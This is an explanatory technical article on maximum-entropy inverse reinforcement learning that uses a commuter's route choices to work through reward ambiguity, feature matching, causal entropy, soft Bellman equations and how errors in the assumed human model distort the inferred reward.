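# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and errors in the assumed human model

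## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for inferring what a person wants from a record of their actions. It assumes that people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) introduced the method to model the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) traces one line of the wider field, inverse reinforcement learning, back to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Psychologists and economists have long studied roughly the same idea under the name "revealed preferences".

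### A driver with three routes

A driver commuting to the same office every morning is always in some *state*, such as being at a particular junction. The driver picks an *action*, which here is one of the roads out of that junction. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead to next states. For example, the slip road usually leads onto a moving motorway but sometimes into a queue. A *reward function* gives each state or step a number for how much the driver values it. A *discount factor*, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. These five parts make up a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a good policy earns a high expected total of discounted reward.

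The driver has three ways to the office. The last column records ten mornings.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Times taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Avenue | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| River road | 30 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that the driver loses one point for each minute and three for each turn, and that the discount factor is 1, so later points count as much as earlier ones. The totals are then −38 for the motorway, −31 for the avenue and −33 for the river road. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from such a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest total, which here is to take the avenue every morning. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from *demonstrations*, recorded sequences of states and actions produced by a person doing the task, and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

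### Why anyone would want the reward

People who can do a task well often cannot write down what they are aiming at. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other things. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could state how much weight to give each one.

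Later evidence supports them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions that researchers had written by hand for self-driving cars. For nine of these functions, they could compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. The sample is small and covers research papers, not cars on the road, but it shows specialists making an obvious mistake.

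Behavioural cloning skips the reward and copies the behaviour, fitting a direct mapping from states to actions as one would fit any other prediction. The copy can fail when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng point out that repeating an expert's path down a motorway is useless, because the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Stuart Russell with the general argument that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a copied policy unusable, while the reward still applies. If roadworks close the avenue, a record of a driver who always took it gives no guidance, but the reward still shows that the river road is next best, at −33 against −38. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose builders recovered a cost for footsteps from expert demonstrations and could then plan steps over different terrain.

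### Too many rewards, or none

The first difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) showed this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by describing every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere. With that reward, every route is equally good for a driver, so any behaviour is optimal.

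Excluding the zero reward does not help much. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three sources of ambiguity. The first is constant rewards, including the zero reward. The second is scale, because doubling every reward value does not change the best policy. The third, which causes the most trouble in practice, is that the observed behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards.

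If the driver took the avenue on all ten mornings, any penalty between 1.25 and 5 minutes per turn would fit the record perfectly. Below that range the motorway would be better than the avenue, and above it the river road would be. Once the roadworks arrive, a driver with a penalty of 1.5 minutes should take the motorway, while one with a penalty of 3 minutes should take the river road. We could not tell these two drivers apart even after watching them take the avenue on ten thousand more mornings.

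As a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates, Ng and Russell proposed taking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer and excludes the zero reward whenever some other reward separates the policies at all. But the rule is a convention, because nothing about the driver makes the widest-margin reward more likely to be the true one.

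Requiring perfect optimality leaves far too many possible rewards for a driver who never varies, but the real record, with its six, three and one, raises the opposite problem. All three routes can be optimal only if they tie. The motorway and the avenue tie only if a turn is as bad as 1.25 extra minutes, and the motorway and the river road only if it is as bad as 2, so both conditions can't hold at once. The only weights on minutes and turns that make this driver's behaviour exactly optimal are therefore zero and zero, which are no use because they make every route equally good.

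Most people's behaviour varies. Ziebart and colleagues observe that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, and that margin methods have serious problems in these cases. Sometimes this happens because the person made a mistake, and sometimes because the researcher's description of the world omits something the person could see, such as a lorry blocking the slip road, which makes sensible behaviour look like a mistake.

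### Matching averages instead

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get useful behaviour without determining which reward is right. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities, or *features*, such as minutes and turns, with unknown weights. The *feature expectations* for a set of paths are the total of each feature along a path, averaged over the paths. (With a discount factor below 1, later steps count for less in the totals.) The driver's feature expectations over the ten mornings are 22.5 minutes and 4.3 turns.

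Let *w* be the list of weights and μ the list of feature expectations. A policy's expected total reward is *w* · μ, the sum of each weight times its feature's average. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected reward under every possible *w*, including the unknown true one. If their feature expectations are at most a small distance ε apart and *w* has length at most 1, their expected rewards differ by at most ε. So a policy that matches the person's feature expectations does as well as the person under the true reward.

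Their algorithm does this in rounds. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes that policy's feature expectations. It then finds the reward weights under which the person outperforms every policy so far by the largest margin, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection for the next round. The algorithm stops when no weights give the person a margin above ε. At the start of each trip, one policy is then picked at random from the collection, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature expectations are close to the person's.

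Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm needs a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only a little faster than the number of features, regardless of the number of states. The person doesn't have to act optimally. If the driver wastes two minutes on an average morning, the copy will also waste about two minutes.

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to deliberately ramming other cars. The algorithm reproduced the character of every style. In the fifth, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The weights behind the matching policy include a very small positive value for collisions, as if the driver had mildly enjoyed them. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only the policy's performance, and they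 say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

Several different behaviours can match the driver's feature averages, and the matching requirement doesn't determine which to choose. Suppose minutes are the only feature, with a target average of 22.5. The driver meets it by taking the motorway on six mornings in ten, the avenue on three and the river road on one. An even split between motorway and avenue also meets it, as does taking the motorway three-quarters of the time and the river road one-quarter. In a hand calculation, the algorithm's result depends on the route it starts from. Starting from the avenue, it ends with the even split. Starting from the motorway, its first policy takes fewer minutes than the driver's average, so it gives minutes a positive weight, which rewards longer commutes. It then adds the river road and stops at the three-quarters and one-quarter mixture,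 which never includes the avenue.

Counting turns as well would resolve the ambiguity for these three routes, but not on a real map. Ziebart and colleagues use 22 features to describe a Pittsburgh road network of more than 300,000 segments. They point out that many rewards fit each policy and many mixtures of policies fit the same averages. They propose choosing, among all the distributions over paths that match those averages, the one that is otherwise as random as possible.

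### The human model and what it is for

Any inference from behaviour to reward needs a *human model*, an assumed rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Some papers call it the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three in common use. The oldest, optimality, assumes that people act to earn the most reward they can expect. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, which is calculated as if the person will act optimally afterwards. The maximum causal entropy model extends the maximum-entropy proposal of Ziebart and colleagues to uncertain environments. It assumes that behaviour is as random as possible for the reward it earns, with each choice using only what is known at the time.

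*Misspecification* is a difference between the assumed human model and how the person actually chooses. Skalse and Abate argue that some misspecification is unavoidable outside narrow domains, because all of these models are much simpler than people.

A person's false belief is enough to make an observer infer the wrong goal. Suppose a driver takes the avenue every morning because last year's roadworks made the motorway take 32 minutes, and the driver doesn't know they have ended. This driver doesn't mind turns. An observer who knows the true travel times and assumes the driver is choosing optimally must conclude that the driver would accept at least 1.25 minutes of extra driving to avoid each turn. If an assistant uses that inference in another town to choose between a 12-minute route with four turns and a 15-minute route with none, it will choose the slower route, even though the driver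 only wants to arrive sooner.

How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for, and Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes. One is imitation, where the reward is a tool for producing behaviour like the person's and doesn't have to be correct as long as the behaviour is good. On the old commute, the mistaken reward does no harm because it sends the car down the avenue, as the driver would. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a commentary on Abbeel and Ng, even interprets their "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies tried so far. Much current work has the same aim. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, derive a reward for language models from expert demonstrations by training a small program to separate the experts' responses from the model's own. They judge the reward by whether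 the model improves.

The other purpose is to learn what the person wants, perhaps so that a machine can pursue it on their behalf, and this requires the inferred reward to be true. The two purposes overlap when imitation has to extend to new environments. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns feature expectations in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Someone who infers a reward only to imitate the person on new roads therefore still needs it to be right about more than the roads in the demonstrations.

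*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can choose almost as well as a person yet may be unable to estimate that person's reward accurately. The paper considers a person who is still finding out what is good, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film, and whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who always picks the person's latest choice will do almost as well as the person. But for any method of estimating the reward, there is some such person for whom the average error never shrinks to zero. If a viewer settles on thrillers, for example, the observer can infer that the viewer likes thrillers best, but not how much less the viewer likes comedies.

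## How does the maximum-entropy method turn demonstrations into a reward?

To choose among the distributions that match the person's feature expectations, Ziebart and colleagues used a rule from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. He argued in 1957 that when partial information fits many probability distributions, we should choose the one with the highest entropy.

### Choosing among the distributions that fit

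*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. If p is the probability of a path, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

where Σ means a sum over all paths and the logarithms are natural ones. Entropy is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely.

A shorter commute than the earlier one has three routes, which take 10, 12 and 15 minutes. Travel time is the only feature, and the driver's demonstrations average 11 minutes. The table compares an equal split across the routes, which doesn't match this average, with three distributions that do.

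| Distribution | 10 min | 12 min | 15 min | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two faster routes only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Fastest and slowest only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.86 |
| Equal split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 12.33 | 1.10 |

Infinitely many other mixtures also average 11 minutes, but all of them have an entropy below 0.86. Choosing the mixture of only the two faster routes would assume that the driver never takes the slowest one, which an average of 11 minutes does not justify.

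### From a matching condition to a reward

The standard tool for maximising something under constraints is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It attaches a price to each constraint and then maximises as if there were no constraints. Write f for a path's list of feature totals, F for the averages in the demonstrations, and θ for a list of prices, one for each feature. One more price, λ, enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise is then

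−Σ p log p + θ · (Σ p f − F) + λ (Σ p − 1).

A tiny increase in the probability of one path changes this quantity at the rate −log p − 1 + θ · f + λ. At the maximum the rate must be zero for every path, so log p equals θ · f plus a constant that is the same for all paths. Taking exponentials, and setting the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p = exp(θ · f) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ · f).

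The expression θ · f is a weighted sum of features, the same form that Abbeel and Ng assumed for a person's reward. Ziebart and colleagues therefore interpret the multipliers as the person's reward weights, although the problem was stated without a reward function. Under this interpretation, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

The commute has only one multiplier, for minutes, and it is negative. If we write it as −w, then w is the penalty per minute. The 12-minute route is exp(−2w) times as likely as the 10-minute route, and the 15-minute route is exp(−5w) times as likely. The average is 11 minutes when w is about 0.397, which gives the probabilities of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09 in the table.

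Suppose a forecaster announces route probabilities in advance, and the loss each morning is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the route the driver takes. Because the maximum-entropy probabilities are exponential in journey time, they give a loss of w times the route's minutes, plus log Z. The long-run average loss therefore depends only on the driver's average journey time, and it is 0.86 for every driver who averages 11 minutes, whatever the mixture of routes. Announcing an even split between the two faster routes would give an average loss of only 0.69 if the driver did split evenly between them, but the loss would be infinite the first time the driver took the slowest route.

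*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proves a general version of this result that also applies to uncertain environments. Given the feature expectations, the maximum-entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case loss of any prediction. This guarantee is about predicting behaviour, so it doesn't show that the driver really has a cost of 0.397 per minute.

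### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the answer but not the values of the weights. To find those, Ziebart and colleagues choose the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is θ · F − log Z, and its gradient with respect to θ is

F − Σ p f,

the observed feature averages minus the averages that the model predicts. The gradient is zero exactly when the two agree. Making the data as probable as possible and maximising entropy under the matching condition therefore lead to the same weights.

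The fit can start from w = 0, where the driver doesn't mind longer journeys and takes each route a third of the time. The model then predicts an average of 12.33 minutes against the observed 11. This is 1.33 minutes too long, so w, the penalty per minute, has to rise. If each step changes w by a tenth of the remaining gap, the first three steps take it to 0.13, 0.21 and 0.26, and the predicted average falls to 11.80, 11.52 and 11.35. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and w settles at 0.397.

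The same procedure also works on the earlier record of six mornings on the motorway, three on the avenue and one on the river road, which no weights except zero could make optimal. It gives a penalty of about 0.25 per minute and 0.14 per turn, so a turn is as bad as roughly 33 seconds of driving. These weights reproduce the six, three and one exactly. The earlier figure of three points per turn was only for illustration and doesn't fit this record. Choosing a slightly worse route no longer contradicts the reward, because the model expects the driver to take that route less often, not never.

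The fitted weights combine how much the driver cares about each minute of travel with how consistently the driver acts on it. The *rationality parameter* multiplies reward in the choice rule, and a large value means few mistakes. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes its range, from zero, where all paths are equally likely, to infinity, where the person always takes the best one. A driver who loses one point per minute and has a rationality parameter of 0.397 behaves the same as one who loses two points per minute and has half that parameter, about 0.2. Only the product of the parameter and the reward weights affects the routes, so most applications set the parameter to 1 and let the weights absorb it.

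### Adding up paths without listing them

With three routes, calculating Z takes three exponentials. But a journey with thirty successive two-way choices has more than a billion possible paths, and a city has far more. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by working on one junction at a time, first backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start.

Suppose the 10-minute route is a single road from home to the office. The other two routes share a 4-minute stretch to a junction, from which one road takes 8 more minutes and the other takes 11. The *backward pass* calculates, for each place, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to finish the journey from there. At the office, no travel remains, so the sum is exp(0) = 1. At the junction, it is exp(−8w) + exp(−11w), or about 0.054 when w is 0.397. At home, it is exp(−10w) for the direct road, plus exp(−4w) times the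 junction's 0.054 for the two routes through the junction. This is about 0.019 + 0.011 = 0.030.

The method saves computation by summarizing all the routes beyond the junction, however many there are, in one number and reusing it in the calculation for home. The probability of each action is its share of the total, so the driver takes the direct road with probability 0.63 and heads for the junction with probability 0.37. At the junction, the driver chooses the shorter road with probability 0.77.

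The *forward pass* uses these probabilities to calculate how often the driver visits each stretch of road. Out of 100 trips, 63 go directly and 37 reach the junction, where 28 take the shorter road and 9 the longer one. The program multiplies the visits to each stretch by its features and adds the results to get the predicted feature totals, here 11 minutes per trip. The gradient is the difference between the predicted and observed totals. The program adjusts the weights and runs both passes again, repeating until the difference is negligible.

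The 2008 pseudocode starts the backward pass by setting the sum to 1 at every state. Osa and colleagues set it to 1 only at the terminal state, so that only paths that reach the destination count. The destination can differ from trip to trip while the reward weights stay the same, which let Ziebart and colleagues fit one set of weights to thousands of taxi journeys across Pittsburgh.

### When an action can have several results

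So far each action has had one certain result. When chance also has a part, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential of a path's reward by the probabilities of the chance events along it:

p ≈ exp(reward of path) × (probability of its chance events) / Z.

They present this as an approximation for cases where randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. It can go badly wrong elsewhere.

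Suppose a driver with the same cost of 0.397 per minute can take either of two routes to work. A back street always takes 12 minutes. The motorway takes 8 minutes if it is clear and 30 if it is jammed, with equal probability, so it averages 19. The 2008 formula predicts that the driver will take the motorway on 71% of mornings. It also predicts a jam on only about one morning in 9,000, although a driver who took the motorway that often would meet one on more than a third of all mornings.

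The error arises because the formula assigns weights to complete paths, including the parts that the driver doesn't control. A clear run on the motorway is the best path, so it receives a large weight, as if the driver could choose it. Ziebart and colleagues explained in 2010 that the formula in effect lets a person ignore chance in exchange for a penalty of minus the logarithm of the outcome's probability. Here the penalty for a clear road is log 2, or 0.69. At 0.397 per minute, that is equivalent to less than two minutes of driving, a smaller loss than a jam would cause.

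*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a more extreme case. A safe path always reaches a goal worth 1, and a shortcut reaches either the goal or a state worth −100, with equal probability. When the discount factor is small enough, the formula predicts that people will prefer the shortcut, even though the safe path always has the higher expected reward.

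An observer who infers rewards with this formula will misread cautious people. In the motorway example, no penalty per minute, positive or negative, brings the predicted share of motorway mornings below about 45%. The model therefore can't fit a driver who sensibly avoids the motorway on nineteen mornings in twenty.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) replaces a heuristic argument for the 2008 formula with an exact one. Among all path distributions that match the observed features, the formula gives the one with the smallest *KL divergence* from the paths that the environment's dynamics alone would produce. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. The difficulty remains, because the distribution may still change the odds of a jam if doing so lets it match the features with a smaller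 total divergence.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published backward and forward passes only approximate the expected feature counts when dynamics are uncertain. Ziebart confirmed the problem in correspondence, and most implementations online had inherited it. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards better in their experiments.

### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

The repair is to count only the randomness in the person's own choices. *Causal entropy* adds up, over the steps of a journey, the uncertainty about the next action given everything that has happened so far:

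H = Σ over steps t of H(action at t | states up to t, actions before t).

No term in this sum depends on events the driver hasn't seen yet. A driver choosing between the motorway and the back street knows the chance of a jam but not whether there is one today. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a path is its causal entropy plus the entropy of chance events in the environment. Maximising ordinary entropy would therefore favour roads simply because their traffic is unpredictable.

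The maximum causal entropy model chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the observed feature expectations. Lagrange multipliers again give a solution in which the multipliers act as reward weights. In place of a single formula for a whole path, the solution consists of equations that link each state to the states after it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

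V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, π is the policy and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. The sum in the Q equation is over possible next states, and the sum in the V equation is over the available actions.

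The equations for Q and V are the *soft Bellman equations*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equations set the value of a state to the value of its best action. Here the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. When one action is much better than the others, the soft value is close to the maximum. When several actions are equally good, the soft value is higher than the value of any of them, because it includes a bonus for having a choice. With ten equally good actions, this bonus is log 10, or about 2.3.

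The expected value in the equation for Q corrects the motorway prediction. The motorway's value is now −0.397 times its average of 19 minutes, or −7.5, and the back street's is −4.8. The predicted share of mornings on which the driver takes the motorway falls from 71% to about 6%. In this model, the driver still occasionally takes the motorway by mistake, but can't choose how the traffic turns out.

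The fitting procedure hardly changes. The program solves the soft Bellman equations by working backwards, runs the policy forwards to predict the feature expectations, and adjusts the weights according to the observed expectations minus the predicted ones. When each action has only one possible result and the discount factor is 1, V is the logarithm of the sum from the old backward pass, and the 2008 and 2010 models coincide. Gleave and Toyer say that interpreting the multipliers as reward weights is "(somewhat) justified", because the equations closely resemble those for planning with a known reward.

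Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal-entropy model, which corrects the earlier treatment of chance, on three simulated agents that chased and avoided one another on a four-by-four grid where moves often failed. The agents followed optimal policies for randomly drawn planning horizons, so neither the new model nor the earlier one described them exactly. The causal-entropy model predicted their actions consistently better. In a second simulation, the researchers learned a cost function from five imperfect demonstrations of a hovering helicopter. A controller that was optimal for this function performed at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. A maximum-margin method performed poorly on the same data because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. Both experiments used artificial behaviour, so they show that the method can handle chance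 and random error, but not that people behave this way.

### What the model claims about people

Maximum entropy began as a rule that an observer should assume no more than the data support. But anyone who uses the result to infer a demonstrator's goal is also making claims about the demonstrator.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the odds between two paths depend only on the difference between their rewards. If a driver takes a 12-minute route 0.45 times as often as a 10-minute one, the same driver should take a 62-minute route 0.45 times as often as a 60-minute one. This is doubtful for real drivers, who may not notice two minutes in an hour. The model also implies that equally good paths are equally likely and that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. A driver who keeps making the same serious mistake, out of habit or because of a false belief, doesn't fit this description.

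The model leaves the source of the randomness unspecified. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, mention that people may know things the observer doesn't, or that their decision process may itself be random. Osa and colleagues point out that economists had reached the same formulas by assuming that people choose optimally but that their choices depend partly on random "shocks" the economist can't see. The same driving record can therefore come from a driver who errs at random or from one who never errs but has private reasons. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a different justification by Ortega and Braun, in which exponential choice probabilities are the best people can do when they begin indifferent between their options and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good.

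The maximum causal entropy model and the Boltzmann-rational model look much the same for a single choice, but over a sequence of choices they differ in how the person values what comes later. In the Boltzmann-rational model, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q\*), where Q\* is its value under the ordinary Bellman equations. Such people make mistakes now but plan as if they will make none later. In the maximum causal entropy model, the soft value V allows for random choices at every later step.

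Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. One path is separate from the start, while the other two share a road before they divide. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the two actions available at A are equally likely because they are equally good, so the separate path gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. The Boltzmann-rational model also gives the paths different probabilities on the return trip from B to A, even though the roads and rewards are the same. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, because paths with equal rewards should be equally likely, and the most probable path should be the best one.

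Their own model has an equally odd consequence. Suppose one action leads to a path worth 1, and another leads to a branch of ten different paths worth 0 each. The single path has weight exp(1), or 2.72, and the branch has total weight 10. The maximum causal entropy model therefore predicts that the person will take the branch with probability 10/12.72, or about 0.79. The path worth 1 is still the most likely of the eleven, at 0.21 against 0.08 for each of the others, but the most likely first action is the wrong one. The Boltzmann-rational model compares only the best path on each side and predicts the branch with probability 0.27. Skalse and Abate make the general point that people who follow the maximum causal entropy model may take suboptimal actions with high probability, while Boltzmann-rational people do not.

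An observer's choice between these models changes the inferred reward. If a person takes the single path 73% of the time, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that its advantage is 1, while one who assumes maximum causal entropy infers 3.3. The extra 2.3 is log 10, the amount required to offset the ten alternatives.

Because the method counts every alternative path, the total weight Z can be infinite even when every reward is negative, as Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge. If every junction offers three roads, each with a reward of −1, then each step triples the number of paths but divides the weight of each path by only about 2.72. The total weight therefore grows by about 10% per step, and the sum over paths of every length is infinite. Discounting or a fixed limit on journey length prevents this, as does fitting the reward to people who reach their destination.

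Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider almost the same network of three paths and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the two overlapping paths split only for a negligible stretch at the end. A driver would hardly think of them as two routes. Mai and colleagues argue that the probabilities should then approach one half for the separate path and one quarter for each of the overlapping ones. The standard model can never give these probabilities when rewards are equal. Economists have long made the same criticism of models in which the odds between two options don't depend on how similar they are to a third.

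Whether one third or one half is right depends on what counts as a separate path, which the researcher decides when drawing the map. Recording which of two lanes a driver uses would double the number of paths along a road and so double the road's weight. The road's reward would then have to fall by log 2 to explain the same behaviour, and it would look as if drivers disliked the road when only the map had changed. But if the paths in a branch really are distinct, each with its own hidden attractions that vary from day to day, a branch with more paths can reasonably be expected to attract more traffic.

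Mai and colleagues have the program learn a second function from the demonstrations, along with the reward. In effect, this function sets a number μ at each state that controls how much the range of choices there adds to the state's value. When μ is 1 everywhere, the result is the ordinary maximum causal entropy model. As μ approaches zero at a junction, the junction's value approaches that of its best exit, and the probabilities of the three paths approach one half, one quarter and one quarter. The drawback is that the program has to estimate more from the same demonstrations.

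The terminology adds to the confusion, because *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* uses "Boltzmann rationality" for the 2008 maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The two models agree for a single decision but can differ greatly for a sequence.

Ziebart and colleagues also preferred their model for a computational reason. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the most probable reward can be hard to find, because a program that improves the weights step by step may stop at a set that is better than similar sets but not the best overall. The maximum-entropy model doesn't have this problem when the outcome of each action is certain. This makes the model convenient, but it isn't evidence that people choose the way the model assumes.

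### Larger problems

The backward and forward passes need a list of states and known dynamics, and the derivation needs a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Researchers have relaxed each of these requirements. Gleave and Toyer show that the maximum-likelihood version still works when a neural network replaces the weighted sum, although the feature-matching justification no longer applies. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, an early system, used such a network to learn rewards from images of simple grid worlds.

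Guided Cost Learning, published in 2016, avoids the full forward pass by drawing sample paths from a policy and weighting them to estimate what the model predicts. It then improves the policy a little after each change to the reward. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the person's actions from those of a policy, while training the policy to fool the classifier. If training reaches equilibrium, the policy matches the person, and the function inside the classifier equals Q − V, the advantage of each action. Recovering the reward from the advantage takes further assumptions, including that each action has only one possible result in a given state. Wiliński and colleagues' recent method for language models, which uses a classifier for expert responses, belongs to the same family.

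More recent work has focused on computing time and theoretical guarantees. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proposes an algorithm that avoids solving a whole planning problem after every change to the reward, which can be prohibitively slow in large environments. The paper also discusses IQ-Learn, a faster alternative whose rewards are difficult to transfer to new environments. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, apply maximum causal entropy to very large populations in which each individual responds to the behaviour of the crowd. They prove that their fitting procedure converges and test it on simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice. They still use the 2010 human model, with soft Bellman equations and choices that are as random as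 the observed averages allow.

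## Why is the estimate accurate when the human model is right?

The weights that maximise entropy under the matching condition also make the demonstrations most probable, so the method has the standard properties of maximum likelihood. The most important is consistency, which means that if the assumed model is correct, the estimate converges with enough data to a reward that would generate the observed behaviour.

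### Why more data rules out wrong rewards

Suppose a driver on the short commute, with routes of 10, 12 and 15 minutes, chooses by the maximum-entropy rule with a penalty of 0.397 per minute. The driver takes the three routes on 63%, 28% and 9% of mornings. An observer who believes the penalty is 0.2 expects 49%, 33% and 18%. If we define a penalty's loss as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the route taken, the average loss is 0.86 for the true penalty and 0.91 for the observer's.

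The difference of about 0.05 is the KL divergence between the true and the assumed probabilities, and it accumulates over time. After 100 mornings the expected gap in log-likelihood is about 5.2, so the true penalty makes a typical record about 175 times as probable as the false one does. KL divergence is positive whenever two distributions differ, so the expected gap grows with the length of the record for every reward that predicts the wrong behaviour.

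When chance affects the outcomes, matching features and maximising likelihood can give different estimates on a short record. Suppose a driver takes the motorway ten times and, through bad luck, meets seven jams instead of the expected five. The driver's average journey time is then unusually high, and feature matching treats part of the excess as evidence of a weaker dislike of delay. Ziebart and colleagues suggest correcting this by fitting the model once, then running the resulting policy to replace the observed averages with expected ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that feature matching and maximum likelihood agree given unlimited data, and that they agree on any record if each action has only one possible result.

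### What mistakes reveal

Two drivers who always take the avenue look the same even if one minds a turn as much as 1.5 extra minutes and the other as much as 3. Random mistakes separate them. Suppose that both choose by the maximum-entropy rule, with a penalty of 0.3 per minute, among the motorway (20 minutes, 6 turns), the avenue (25 minutes, 2 turns) and the river road (30 minutes, 1 turn). Over 100 mornings we should expect these counts:

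| Route | Driver who minds a turn as much as 1.5 minutes | Driver who minds a turn as much as 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 35 | 7 |
| Avenue | 48 | 60 |
| River road | 17 | 33 |

Each driver still prefers the avenue, but the drivers differ in which other routes they take by mistake. The logarithm of the odds between two routes equals the difference between their rewards, so the number of times a driver takes each route shows how much worse the alternatives are for that driver. The counts also show what each driver would do if roadworks closed the avenue.

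*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds the same effect when people compare pairs of paths. Noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than perfect ones if the judge errs more often when the paths are close in value, because the error rate then shows how much better one path is, while perfect comparisons show only which is better.

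Skalse and colleagues add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. For example, if a driver takes a wrong turn one morning in ten regardless of the consequences, we can't infer from those mistakes how bad a wrong turn is.

Mistakes can also be too rare to help. If a driver takes the worse of two routes once in a thousand mornings, a record of 100 mornings has about a 90% chance of containing no such mistake. If it contains none, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference in reward between the routes is infinite.

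### How many demonstrations are enough?

Ziebart and colleagues sketch an argument about sampling error in the feature averages. Suppose that we rescale each feature so that its total for a path lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, says that the average over m demonstrations misses the true value by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With K features, the probability that at least one average misses by that much is at most K times larger. To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

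m = log(2K / δ) / (2ε²).

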